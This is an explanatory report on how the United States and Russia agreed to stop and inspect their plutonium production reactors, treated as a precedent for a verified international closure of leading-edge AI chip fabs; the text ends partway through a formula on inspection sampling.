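# The verified shutdown of US and Russian plutonium production reactors as a precedent for closing chip fabs

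## Production reactors, chip fabs and what closing them means

A production reactor is a nuclear reactor built to make plutonium for weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union built 27 of them during the Cold War. In September 1997, when all but three had stopped, the United States and Russia agreed to keep the stopped ones shut and to let each other's inspectors check. The last three, which also heated Siberian cities, ran until 2008 and 2010.

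A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A small number of fabs make the processors that companies use to train large AI models, and some people who fear what future models could do want an international agreement to limit or stop that production. The United States and Russia, though rivals, shut down a whole class of industrial plant, their plutonium production reactors, and opened it to inspection. How much of that experience applies to fabs depends first on how the two kinds of plant work.

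### How a production reactor works

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with a little uranium-235 mixed in. Inside a reactor the uranium-235 atoms split and throw off neutrons. Some of those neutrons split more uranium-235 and keep the chain reaction going. Others end up in uranium-238, and the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* gives the steps that follow:

uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

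Each of the last two arrows marks a beta decay, in which a neutron in the nucleus turns into a proton, making the atom a different element.

The first full-scale reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, were 1,200-ton graphite cylinders with 2,004 aluminum tubes running through them. Operators filled the tubes with uranium slugs about the size of a roll of quarters and pumped river water past them at 30,000 gallons a minute. The Siberian reactors followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Von Hippel and Bunn's *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium-Production Reactors* describes a graphite block with 2,700 vertical channels, each typically holding a stack of 70 slugs.

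The longer the slugs stay in the core, the more of their plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. In a bomb, those neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, so that the weapon blows itself apart before it has released much energy. Operators who want weapon material therefore take the slugs out after a short time. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium*, the resulting plutonium is typically about 93 percent plutonium-239. Around 6 percent is plutonium-240.

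Short irradiation is a poor way to generate electricity, so power reactors leave their fuel in for much longer. How long the fuel stays in is therefore a fairly good sign of what a reactor is for, but a less reliable sign of whether its plutonium is dangerous. The National Academy of Sciences also concluded that a simple bomb made from power-reactor plutonium would still explode with a force of one to a few kilotons.

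After discharge, workers reprocess the used fuel by dissolving it and separating out the plutonium. They do this because nobody can build a bomb from plutonium that is still inside a radioactive slug, and because the fuel corrodes in storage. Power-reactor fuel consists of ceramic pellets in zirconium tubes and can sit in a pond for decades. Production-reactor fuel had to last only a few months and then dissolve easily in acid, so its designers chose uranium metal in a thin aluminum skin. After a year or so under water, the skin develops pinholes. Water then reaches the uranium, which oxidizes, swells and can absorb enough hydrogen to catch fire in air.

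Carefully controlling the water chemistry would prevent this, but the Siberian ponds lacked the equipment, and each reactor discharged about 1,000 tons of fuel a year. According to von Hippel and Bunn, Russia therefore kept separating weapon-grade plutonium through the 1990s, although its stockpile already far exceeded its needs.

The cooling water also carries off a great deal of heat. Soviet engineers used this heat to make steam for turbines and to warm the hot-water networks that heat Russian cities. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), an audit for the US Congress, found that the reactor at Zheleznogorsk supplied 60 percent of that city's heat and 98 percent of its electricity. Two more reactors at Seversk supplied about 70 percent of residents' heat and electricity, and the plant had sold its surplus to neighboring Tomsk since 1973. Nearly 300,000 people depended on the three reactors,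 in places where winter temperatures can fall to minus 40.

Heat was originally a by-product of making plutonium in the three reactors. After 1993, according to NNSA (2008), the US agency that later helped to replace them, the reactors ran for heat and electricity, and plutonium was the by-product. Their fuel still produced weapon-grade plutonium whenever they ran, up to 1.2 tons a year from the three together. GAO estimated that this was enough for about 300 weapons, at 4 kilograms each. The reactors could supply heat without making weapon-grade plutonium only with a different fuel. The 1997 agreement originally relied on changing the fuel, an approach called core conversion.

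### The two fleets

Of the 14 American reactors, nine stood at Hanford and five at the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina. Only one, Hanford's N Reactor, also generated electricity. The operators shut it down in 1987 for safety work after the Chernobyl accident and never restarted it. GAO reports that every American production reactor was shut down by 1989, but the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that Savannah River's K Reactor restarted in 1992 and stopped almost at once.

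The 13 Soviet reactors were at Mayak in the Urals, where the first began operating in June 1948, and at Seversk and Zheleznogorsk in Siberia (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Countries*). Seversk had five reactors, and Zheleznogorsk had three, which were in a cavern about 250 meters under a mountain. Ten of the 13 had stopped by the end of 1992. In *The Cessation of Production of Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Russia*, the Russian physicist Diakov (1994) attributed this to nuclear arms reductions.

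Twenty-four of the 27 reactors had stopped before the two governments signed anything about them. The owners had more plutonium than they could use and, in most cases, no other reason to keep the reactors running. Diplomacy added a promise not to restart them, a way to check that promise, and a long effort to deal with the three reactors that also served another purpose.

### How a leading-edge fab works

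Chip production begins with a wafer start, when a blank silicon disc 300 millimeters across enters the line. Machines lay a thin film on it, coat the film with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto that layer, wash away the exposed or the unexposed parts, and etch the pattern into the material below. Then they clean the wafer and begin again with the next layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers and often more than a thousand steps, and a wafer takes roughly three months to complete them.

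The finest patterns require an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, then uses mirrors to direct it from a patterned plate, called the mask, onto the wafer. At the end of production, testers check which chips on the wafer work. The share that work is called the yield, and a new fab can take many months to raise it to a profitable level.

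An AI accelerator combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which it needs to be useful for large models. This memory consists of stacked chips placed right beside the processor. A process called advanced packaging joins the two into one unit on separate production lines, often in a separate building. Making an accelerator therefore requires at least three kinds of factory, one each for logic, memory and packaging.

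A production reactor running on metal fuel made plutonium whenever it operated, whereas a fab makes accelerator chips only if its operators load the masks for them, and the same machines can make phone processors instead. In principle, this makes it much easier to stop making the forbidden product while still making the permitted ones, but it also makes it easier to switch back.

### Who owns the fabs, and what else they make

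Three companies make leading-edge logic chips as of late 2026: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, reports that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging used in frontier accelerators. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory.

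Samsung and Intel, the two smaller producers, are trying to catch up with TSMC. In August, 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불* that Samsung would open a plant in Taylor, Texas, before the end of the year, with Tesla's AI5 chip among its first products. Intel was using its newest process, 18A, for its own PC processors. In December, Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer because TSMC could not keep up with orders, according to Lee (2026) in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*.

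TSMC's sales give some idea of what else would stop if its most advanced fabs closed. The revenue shares below are for the third quarter of 2026 and come from 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. The products come from Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*, and from heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. The nanometer figures name generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.

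| TSMC process | Share of wafer revenue | Examples of chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-nanometer | 8% | New flagship phone processors |
| 3-nanometer | 33% | Apple and MediaTek processors |
| 5-nanometer (including 4-nanometer variants) | 28% | Nvidia Blackwell and AMD MI300 accelerators |

TSMC (2026) put high-performance computing at 66 percent of its second-quarter revenue, smartphones at 22 percent, connected devices at 5 percent and cars at 4 percent. The high-performance computing category includes even entry-level PC processors, as the hardware site 3DTested points out, so the 66 percent is not all AI. Revenue is also a poor measure of wafer volume, because accelerator wafers and phone wafers may sell for different prices. AI is still plainly the largest part of the business, but leading-edge fabs also supply chips for phones and PCs, roughly as the Siberian reactors also supplied district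 heating.

The number of plants is also growing. TSMC's chief executive said in October that the company had nearly 25 building projects under way (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). They include 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants planned for Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. TSMC was also discussing using capacity at Terafab, a plant Elon Musk plans to build, but insisted on running any such factory itself.

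### Why some people want to limit AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten observe that most proposals for international AI agreements rely on controlling hardware. The reasoning is that the most dangerous systems need very large numbers of accelerators, which are physical objects that inspectors can count, while software and research ideas can cross a border unseen. Production is also concentrated in so few fabs, memory makers and packaging plants that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If that failed, governments could halt production altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

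The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. A halt to chip production would not affect the accelerators that already exist, 20.2 million by its estimate, including hundreds of thousands or more whose owners nobody has identified. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, smaller and simpler fabs will start to matter, and those are easier to hide.

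### Four ways a plant can end up

"Closed" can describe plants in very different conditions. These plants differ in their restart time, which is the time from a decision to resume forbidden production until the first usable output.

A long shutdown does not prove that a plant has closed permanently, because an idle plant still has its equipment in place. Savannah River's L Reactor closed in 1968, and its owners refurbished it and restarted it in 1985. K Reactor shut down in 1988 and ran again briefly in 1992. These intervals are upper limits on how long a restart takes, since nobody was trying to restart L for much of its 17 idle years.

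A sealed plant is closed up with its structure still in place. Sealing can be as light as an inspector's tamper-evident seal on a door or valve, which hardly slows a restart but makes it visible. Nuclear Engineering International describes more drastic measures at two US sites. At most of the Hanford reactors, crews tore out the pumps, tunnels and auxiliary buildings and left only the core and its shielding under a steel roof. At Savannah River, contractors filled two reactors with concrete for about $73 million each, compared with an estimated $250 million each for full demolition. Anyone who wanted plutonium after that would almost certainly do better to build a new reactor than to restart one of these.

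A converted plant keeps running but makes only permitted products. The 1997 agreement, as first signed, called for converting the three Siberian reactors, replacing a 1994 plan to shut them down. (K and L don't count as converted in this sense, because the reactors no longer run, although their buildings now store plutonium and used fuel.) Conversion preserves the supply of whatever the public depends on, whether heat or phone chips. However, it probably also leaves the shortest restart time of the four, because the staff are at work, the machines are warm and supplies are arriving. Operators of a converted reactor would have to swap the fuel back, and those of a converted fab would need masks, memory and packaging. Nobody has measured these restart times, so the ranking is an inference from how the plants work.

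Once a plant is dismantled, restarting production takes as long as building a new plant, which for fabs may be shorter than one would expect. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. Samsung began installing equipment at its Taylor plant in July 2026 and aimed to have the plant running by November or December. It planned to break ground on a second plant at the same site at the end of 2026 and reach volume production there in 2030. These are company schedules, and they assume experienced staff and suppliers who are willing to sell. A country that could not buy EUV machines would be in a far worse position, so the handling of a dismantled fab's machines may matter more than that of its building.

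### What the evidence can show

Treaty texts show what governments promised, and monitoring records show what inspectors later saw at the sites they were allowed to visit. Government audits cover cost and delay well, but those on the reactors are mostly American and rely on interviews for the Russian side. Published proposals on AI chips are untested designs. Fabs that stopped because of accidents, weak markets or export controls can show how physically hard a restart is, but none of their owners was trying to deceive an inspector. The reactor closures are documented, but no fab has ever closed under a treaty, so any conclusion about such a closure has to be inferred from these other cases.

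## What the 1994 and 1997 agreements required

The United States and Russia signed an agreement to shut down their production reactors in 1994, but it never took effect. The 1997 agreement called for converting the cores of the last three reactors instead of shutting them down. In 2003 the two governments returned to the plan of shutting them down, and the United States agreed to pay for the power plants that would replace them. In all three agreements, both countries promised not to restart any reactor they had already stopped.

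### How the talks began

In January 1992 President Yeltsin committed Russia to ending plutonium production by 2000. Russians worried about the safety of the reactors, while foreign governments worried about the plutonium. The fullest account of what followed is Perry's *Stemming Russia's Plutonium Tide* (1997). Perry worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which lobbied for the reactor project, and relied mainly on American officials and papers, so the account is better on Washington's reasoning than on Moscow's.

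Congress supplied some of the pressure. The United States had planned to contribute $75 million to a storage facility for military plutonium near Mayak. Representative Edward Markey sponsored an amendment to the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 1994 that withheld the money until the secretary of state certified that Russia had committed to halting the chemical separation of weapon-grade plutonium and was taking "all practical steps" to do so as early as possible.

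The amendment targeted reprocessing. Russia could not store its used fuel for long, so it could stop reprocessing only by shutting the reactors or changing their fuel. But the amendment required Russia only to commit to a halt. On March 16, 1994, US energy secretary Hazel O'Leary and Viktor Mikhailov, head of Russia's atomic energy ministry, Minatom, signed a protocol in which Russia proposed to stop producing and separating weapon-grade plutonium within a year of getting another source of energy. The next day, Secretary of State Warren Christopher certified that Russia had met Markey's conditions, though all three reactors were still running.

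Perry credits the amendment with giving both governments a reason to negotiate, which seems fair. But by the time of the certification, most of the amendment's leverage had been used up in return for a promise that set no date.

The protocol was also vague about American funding. The United States offered to help find financing for a study of gas turbines at Tomsk and to help attract foreign lenders to a half-built coal plant near Zheleznogorsk. It would consider taking part in converting the reactors only if Russia found the financing.

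### The 1994 agreement

Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed the U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Concerning the Shutdown of Plutonium Production Reactors* in Washington on June 23, 1994. It has three short articles and an annex that lists the reactors. Its main terms were:

- Every listed reactor would permanently cease operating "no later than the year 2000", and those that had already stopped would not resume.
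- The governments would agree on steps toward shutdown, on the understanding that replacement heat and electricity should be developed "on the same schedule".
- Neither government would use plutonium in nuclear weapons if a listed reactor had produced it after the agreement entered into force.
- Within six months of signing, the governments would develop procedures to assure compliance with that ban on weapons use.
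- Either government could terminate the agreement at any time on one year's written notice.

The clause on replacement energy did not specify who would build or pay for the power plants, or what would happen if they were late. An American official could read the year 2000 as a fixed date, while a Russian official could read it as depending on the power plants. According to Perry, the negotiators could not agree on how far shutdown should depend on outside money, so they left the connection unclear.

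The March protocol had envisaged that each side would inspect the other's production facilities and stores of new plutonium, but the June agreement called for compliance procedures only for the ban on weapons use. It had no procedure for confirming that a stopped reactor had stayed stopped, which is the part of the later arrangement most relevant to a closed chip fab.

The exit clause allowed a government to restart its reactors a year after giving notice, even though Article I called the shutdown permanent. The ban on weapons use would still cover all the plutonium made while the agreement was in force.

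The annex lists 13 reactors in each country, one fewer than the United States had built. It leaves out Savannah River's K Reactor, which the United States would therefore have been free to restart under the 1994 agreement. The annex gives no reason for the omission. Washington may have wanted to keep K available, but that is a guess.

### Why the 1994 agreement never took effect

The agreement could enter into force only after the governments exchanged diplomatic notes, and they never did. The White House later explained in a fact sheet, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997), that Russia had held the agreement back because there was no alternative energy plan for the two Siberian regions. Perry gives more weight to the dispute over who would pay for such a plan. The two explanations are compatible, since a plan could not have supplied heat without financing.

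One study estimated that replacing the reactors with coal or gas plants would cost $700 million to $1 billion, and another estimated $1 billion to $3 billion for new nuclear plants. Borrowing the money was difficult because local utilities charged their customers only a fraction of what the energy cost, so the World Bank and similar lenders had little prospect of repayment.

The governments also disagreed about what to build. Minatom wanted new nuclear plants. American officials thought these would cost too much and take too long, and many did not want to fund a ministry that might spend the money on more reprocessing. Local officials in Siberia mostly backed the coal and gas projects. In a letter to Gore in February 1994, Chernomyrdin had written that any solution must meet the "social needs" of the two regions, which the Americans could easily have taken to mean heat and electricity. According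 to Perry, it later became obvious that Chernomyrdin also meant the thousands of jobs at the reactors.

Talks on compliance went ahead anyway, and by December 1994 they had almost produced an agreement covering both the reactors and the plutonium stores. Russia then broke off the talks because, it said, the two countries still had no agreement on exchanging classified data. Perry concludes that the dispute over money had finally stopped the talks on inspection.

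### From shutdown to conversion

In late 1992, staff of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute had privately suggested a solution, core conversion, to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The laboratory does technical work for the US Department of Energy, and its staff had twice helped change the fuel of Hanford's N Reactor. The US government resisted the idea for years. Some officials feared that once the reactors stopped making weapon-grade plutonium, nobody would hurry to replace them. They were also uneasy about helping to upgrade reactors that could never meet Western safety standards.

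They changed their minds because of the cost. A joint study in 1995 estimated that converting all three reactors would cost about $160 million, less than a quarter of what the cheapest replacement would cost. Conversion would also preserve the reactors' jobs and heat supply.

Minatom's interests had also shifted, because the government had stopped buying its newly separated plutonium well before Minatom signed the 1997 agreement. In October 1994 Russia announced that it would no longer turn this plutonium into metal for weapons, and Perry reports that the defense ministry stopped paying Minatom for it at the same time. Fox News' *Russia Shuts Down Nuclear Reactor Producing Weapons Grade Plutonium* dates the end of government purchases at Seversk to 1993. Perry cites an estimate that by April 1995 the operators were receiving 20 percent less than it cost to run the reactors.

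O'Leary and Mikhailov agreed in January 1996 to go ahead with the design work. O'Leary then made the American share of the funding, $10 million, conditional on US access to the plutonium that the reactors would produce before their conversion.

The main dispute in 1996 was over how much of that plutonium American monitors could see. The United States asked for access to everything produced after Russia's October 1994 announcement, while Russia offered access only to what it would produce after signing. In January 1997 they agreed that monitors would have access to plutonium produced since early 1995, which was much closer to the American position. The negotiators estimated that this would amount to nine tons by 2000.

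Meanwhile, US officials had spent much of the year arguing over whether the Energy or Defense Department would run the project. Both departments wanted it. Congress chose Energy, but the National Security Council staff then announced that Defense would run it. In December the departments agreed that Defense would request the money and that Energy would serve as its technical adviser for a year. Perry partly blames this dispute for the slow renegotiation of the 1994 agreement.

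### The 1997 agreement

Gore and Chernomyrdin signed the new agreement in Moscow on September 23, 1997, and it entered into force the same day, according to the State Department's list of *Treaty Actions*. The governments no longer required an exchange of notes, the step at which the 1994 agreement had failed. They also dropped the word "shutdown" from the title, which now described an agreement "concerning cooperation regarding" the reactors.

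The White House fact sheet sets out the main duties:

- Neither country would restart any production reactor that had already shut down. This applied to all 14 American reactors and to ten of Russia's 13.
- Russia would convert its other three reactors by 2000, with American help, so that they stopped making weapon-grade plutonium.
- Russia would shut the converted reactors at the end of their normal lifetimes, with due regard for safety.
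- Russia would keep out of nuclear weapons the plutonium that it produced before conversion, along with any uranium that it recovered from the new fuel afterward.

The count of 14 suggests that K Reactor, missing from the 1994 annex, now came under the ban on restarts.

The converted reactors would still make some plutonium, though Perry reports that the amount would fall by a factor of at least 10 to 100 and that the material would be poorly suited to weapons. The governments therefore based the obligation on the plutonium's grade and defined the forbidden grade in Article III.

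They also filled the gap in the 1994 text by adding an annex on verification. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign Agreements On Plutonium-Production Reactors* describes a detailed annex that covered the stopped reactors as well as the plutonium. A Joint Implementation and Compliance Commission would oversee the work, resolve any issues and consider further measures. The fact sheet mentions no outside arbiter and no penalty. A government that suspected cheating could raise it in the commission, and after that would have only ordinary diplomacy.

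A separate contract, the U.S. Department of Defense and Minatom's *Agreement Concerning Modification of Seversk and Zheleznogorsk Plutonium Production Reactors* (1997), covered funding. It set December 31, 2000 as the date for ending production of the prohibited grade of plutonium and committed the Pentagon to no more than $10 million. In a side letter, the Pentagon said it intended to provide up to $70 million more, which would have brought the American share to about half of the estimated $150 million cost.

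The Pentagon would release its assistance in stages, as Minatom met milestones that both sides had agreed to in writing. If Minatom missed a milestone or the Pentagon failed to deliver the promised support, either side could call for consultations. If the consultations failed, either side could suspend the contract. American auditors could check up to three times a year, on 30 days' notice, how Minatom used the assistance, and they kept this right for three years after the contract ended.

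This contract ran for four years at most, and either party could terminate it on one year's notice. These exit terms applied only to the conversion project. The White House fact sheet gives neither a duration nor an exit clause for the main agreement. This separation proved useful when conversion later failed, because the contract's suspension clause did not release either government from its promise not to restart the reactors already shut down.

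Russia missed the 2000 deadline. In August 2001 the Norwegian environmental group Bellona reported a government decree that allowed the Seversk reactors to run until the end of 2005 and the Zheleznogorsk reactor until the end of 2006 (Bellona 2001). Bellona also said the agreement required weapon-grade production to end by 2002 and 2003, so the governments may already have moved the original deadline. In February 2003 Russia's prime minister signed an order to close the reactors by 2005 and 2006, but American officials expected them to run for up to eight more years (Digges 2003), which proved closer to what happened.

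The delay also meant that Russia produced more plutonium than expected. In 1997 the governments had estimated that 4.5 to 9 tons would come under monitoring. By 2008 the three reactors had produced 18 tons since 1994, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors* (2008), which relied on a single unnamed source. The excess is evidence that Russia kept producing plutonium for longer than it had promised, but not that it put any of the material into weapons. The treaty texts establish only what each government owed the other, so judging whether they complied requires looking at the monitoring.

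### The 2003 amendment

By 2001 the two governments had given up on conversion because of cost, safety, and the highly enriched uranium that the new fuel would have contained. They agreed to replace the reactors instead. US energy secretary Spencer Abraham and Russian atomic energy minister Alexander Rumyantsev signed the new arrangement in Vienna on March 12, 2003. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* lists three documents that took effect that day: an amendment to the 1997 agreement, an amendment to its accompanying memorandum, and an implementing agreement on ending production at the three reactors.

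According to the Energy Department's announcement, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia Agreement on Russian Plutonium Reactor Shutdowns*, the United States would support refurbishing a fossil-fuel plant at Seversk and building a new one at Zheleznogorsk. Russia would shut down and decommission the reactors, which would keep operating until the replacement plants were running. Russia had proposed a similar arrangement in the protocol of March 1994, with replacement energy coming before closure, but the United States took nine years to agree to it and pay for it.

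The United States now worried that it might build two power plants and the reactors would still keep running. NNSA's *Elimination of Weapons Grade Plutonium Production* explains how the program addressed this risk. In early 2005 Rosatom, Minatom's successor, issued decrees that identified the critical steps for shutting down each reactor. The program then tied those steps to milestones in building and starting up the new plants, so that the reactors moved toward closure at about the same pace as construction.

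The shutdown also depended on things outside the main agreement. American contractors could not start work in the closed cities until the governments signed separate access agreements in July 2003 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2003). The implementing agreement did not cover retraining or new businesses for the reactor workers, and NNSA looked to other countries to pay for these. The "social needs" in Chernomyrdin's letter were still partly unmet. A Russian news agency had estimated that closure could displace up to 9,500 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Agree to Plutonium Reactor Shutdown*.

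The table compares what the three agreements required for the last three Russian reactors.

| Agreement | Obligation | Deadline | Condition | Who would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 (never in force) | Permanent shutdown | 2000 | Replacement energy "on the same schedule" | Not settled |
| 1997 | Conversion, with shutdown at the end of the reactors' normal lives | End of 2000 | American help, released by milestone | The United States and Russia, about half each |
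| 2003 | Permanent shutdown | Targets of 2008 for Seversk and 2011 for Zheleznogorsk | Replacement plants in operation | The United States for the plants; Russia responsible for shutdown and decommissioning |

Russia beat the target dates set in 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Plutonium-Producing Reactors Closed* reports that it closed the two Seversk reactors seven and eight months before the end of 2008. The Zheleznogorsk reactor stopped in 2010. Three reactors are a small sample, but Russia met the deadlines that were tied to new sources of heat after missing an earlier one that came before any were available.

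### What each side gave up

The United States gave up the right to restart reactors that it had already stopped and no longer needed, let Russian monitors check them, and offered money. Russia gave up the same right for ten of its own reactors and promised to end production of weapon-grade plutonium at three more, whose output its military had already stopped buying. Neither government gave up plutonium production that it still wanted for weapons. Russia did need the heat, electricity and jobs that the three reactors provided, and it held out until somebody else paid for at least the heat and electricity.

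In return, the United States got a limit on the growth of Russia's plutonium stock and could see where the new plutonium went. The White House described the agreement as the first to limit the two countries' warhead materials, whereas earlier treaties had limited missiles and bombers.

The duties were only partly reciprocal. Both countries promised not to restart reactors, and both accepted seals on the ones that had stopped. But the United States was no longer producing plutonium, so the ban on using new plutonium in weapons affected only Russia, and only American monitors had new plutonium to check. Russia might have found this hard to accept without something to inspect in return. In November 1994, O'Leary proposed that Russians visit stopped American reactors in exchange for access to the three running Russian ones. Russia refused and offered visits to its stopped reactors instead. By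 June 1995, it had agreed to mutual visits that included the running reactors and Savannah River.

A government that agreed to close its leading-edge fabs would give up much more than Russia did, because TSMC cannot keep up with its orders, whereas Minatom had no buyer for its plutonium. The 2003 arrangement may still be a useful model, since it tied each step toward closure to a working substitute for what the public would lose. For fabs, that substitute could be another source of phone and PC processors, but not of AI accelerators, since the agreement's purpose would be to stop their production. Accelerator buyers would have to go without or be compensated in some other way.

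## How the stopped reactors were monitored and whether they stayed stopped

None of the 24 production reactors that had stopped before the 1997 agreement has run since, and the last three Siberian reactors have also stayed shut. American and Russian inspectors checked the stopped reactors on short annual visits that cost very little. The record is good, but it was an easy test because both governments had more plutonium than they wanted and no reason to restart anything. North Korea, which did have a reason, restarted its reactor at Yongbyon twice, first after removing inspectors' seals and again after letting technicians partly disable it.

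### Annual visits and seals

Under the 1997 agreement, each government could send monitors to each of the other's stopped reactors once a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* quotes the limits on these visits. In the first year, monitors could spend up to five days at a reactor and use up to 30 person-days (one person-day is one monitor working for one day). After that, the limits fell to four days and 16 person-days a year at each site.

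Even if each of the 24 reactors counted as a separate site, the later limit would allow only 384 person-days a year for both countries combined, which is less than two full-time jobs, not counting travel and paperwork. Monitoring a factory that is still running takes far more work. From 1988 to 2001 the United States kept a permanent inspection post at the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, east of Moscow. According to Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, a post of this kind housed about 30 inspectors and cost about $10 million a year. Inspectors at Votkinsk had to check everything large enough to hold a banned missile, while inspectors at a shut-down reactor only had to confirm that nothing had changed since the previous year.

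The monitors could also install tamper-evident seals or other agreed devices. The agreement called for enough of them that nobody could run the reactor "without breaking seals or being detected by the other monitoring equipment". A seal on a main water valve can be enough, because no production reactor can run without cooling water.

At first, both countries chose to rely on visual inspections and photographs rather than seals. Each year's monitors could compare what they found with the previous year's photographs. The monitors concentrated on the control rooms, the pumps, the cooling-water intake pipes, and the rooms where fuel came out. Later they added seals at a few key points and checked those too.

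The visits went as expected, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, but the report cites no source for this and doesn't list the visits or what each one found. GAO reported in 2004 that US and Russian personnel regularly inspected the stopped reactors. NNSA was in charge on the American side and worked with the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to NNSA's *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement*.

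After an early monitoring visit to Hanford, in 1998, the Energy Department gave the delegation a plaque mounted with a disabled control panel for monitoring reactor temperatures. The panel is now in the collection described in the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *U.S.-Russia Plutonium Agreement Plaque*.

The weakness of annual visits is that operators could restart a reactor the day after the inspectors left and have almost a year before anyone came back. GAO's figure of up to 1.2 tons of plutonium a year for the last three Siberian reactors implies that one of them could produce about 400 kilograms in that time, enough for roughly 100 weapons. But it is hard to see how Russia could have done this secretly with a reactor that had been idle for years. The crew would have needed to repair it, bring in about 1,000 tons of fresh fuel a year and reprocess the spent fuel, and the reactor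 would have given off a large amount of heat throughout.

More seriously, the monitors could visit only the reactors on the agreed list. Two other reactors at Mayak, which make tritium (a form of hydrogen used in weapons) and other isotopes, are not on it. Diplomats have discussed a wider treaty that would ban all production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Zhang (2000) explained that verifying such a treaty would in principle cover every facility that could produce or divert weapon material. The 1997 agreement was much cheaper to monitor partly because it did not include a search for undeclared plants.

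A reactor could eventually leave the monitoring regime altogether, once both governments agreed that its dismantling was irreversible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, has a similar rule. It divides plants that no longer operate into three categories:

- A shutdown plant still contains nuclear material and could restart.
- A closed-down plant has stopped and no longer contains nuclear material, but its equipment is still there.
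- A decommissioned plant has lost the equipment and structures it needs to operate, or they no longer work.

The IAEA keeps a list of essential equipment for each type of plant. It stops inspecting a plant only after verifying that the critical items are gone and accounting for any leftover nuclear material. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* concludes that, until then, it would usually be enough to disable key equipment, seal it and inspect it every one to three years. By that standard, the annual visits to the stopped reactors were, if anything, more frequent than necessary.

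### Checking the stored plutonium

The three Siberian reactors kept producing weapon-grade plutonium after 1997, so American monitors also had to check that Russia was keeping it out of weapons. This was harder than checking a stopped reactor, because an inspector can see whether a pump is missing but can't tell by sight whether a closed container holds plutonium.

Russia stored the plutonium as oxide powder in containers about the size of a coffee can. Each held roughly 4 kilograms of oxide, including about 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, so the 18 tons that the reactors made after 1994 would fill about 5,100 cans. Each can had an identifying tag and a seal that would show whether anyone had opened it. Once a year, American inspectors randomly picked a few of the cans filled during the previous year, and staff brought them out of the vault.

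The White House fact sheet in Disarmament Diplomacy describes what was supposed to happen next. The inspectors would measure the contents to make sure that the plutonium was both weapon-grade and newly produced. Both properties are measurable from outside the can:

- **Grade.** Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit gamma rays at different energies, so a detector that separates the energies can estimate how much of each is present.
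- **Age.** Fresh plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows roughly when the reprocessing took place.

The grade is the more important of the two. Russia also has plutonium from reprocessed power-reactor fuel, which NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) covers. If Russia filled the cans with this plutonium, it could use the new weapon-grade plutonium in weapons. It would gain very little by filling them with old weapon-grade plutonium, because it would have to replace each kilogram it took out with one from its military stock.

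According to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, the inspectors had until then made only a gross radiation count, which showed that a can contained something radioactive. They had not used instruments that could detect neutrons or distinguish gamma-ray energies, so they could not confirm that the cans contained plutonium. GAO had written in 2004 that American representatives "verify the quantities" of plutonium that the reactors had produced. The 2008 account is more specific and is probably the better guide to what the inspectors could establish.

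The tags and seals still had some value as a deterrent. As long as they stayed intact, anyone who later brought better instruments would discover a deception, and Russia would have known this when it filled the cans. But the deterrent depends on the United States eventually getting access to the cans with such instruments.

The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* doesn't explain why the inspectors had not made the fuller measurements. Secrecy is a plausible reason. In a 2003 discussion of a separate plan to store plutonium from dismantled warheads, Hafemeister reported that Russia treated the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 as secret. Some Russians also feared that inspections would let the stronger country spy on the weaker one, and Americans were making many more visits to Russia than Russians were making to the United States.

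Money could overcome some of this reluctance. When the United States was buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, a $100 million prepayment helped it get more intrusive monitoring at the plants that processed the uranium. Hafemeister also thought monitoring could become more thorough as the two sides gained experience and trust.

Even with good instruments, testing only a few cans is much better at catching large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. Suppose a fraction *f* of the cans is fake and inspectors test *n* of them. The chance that they find at least one fake is about:

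1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

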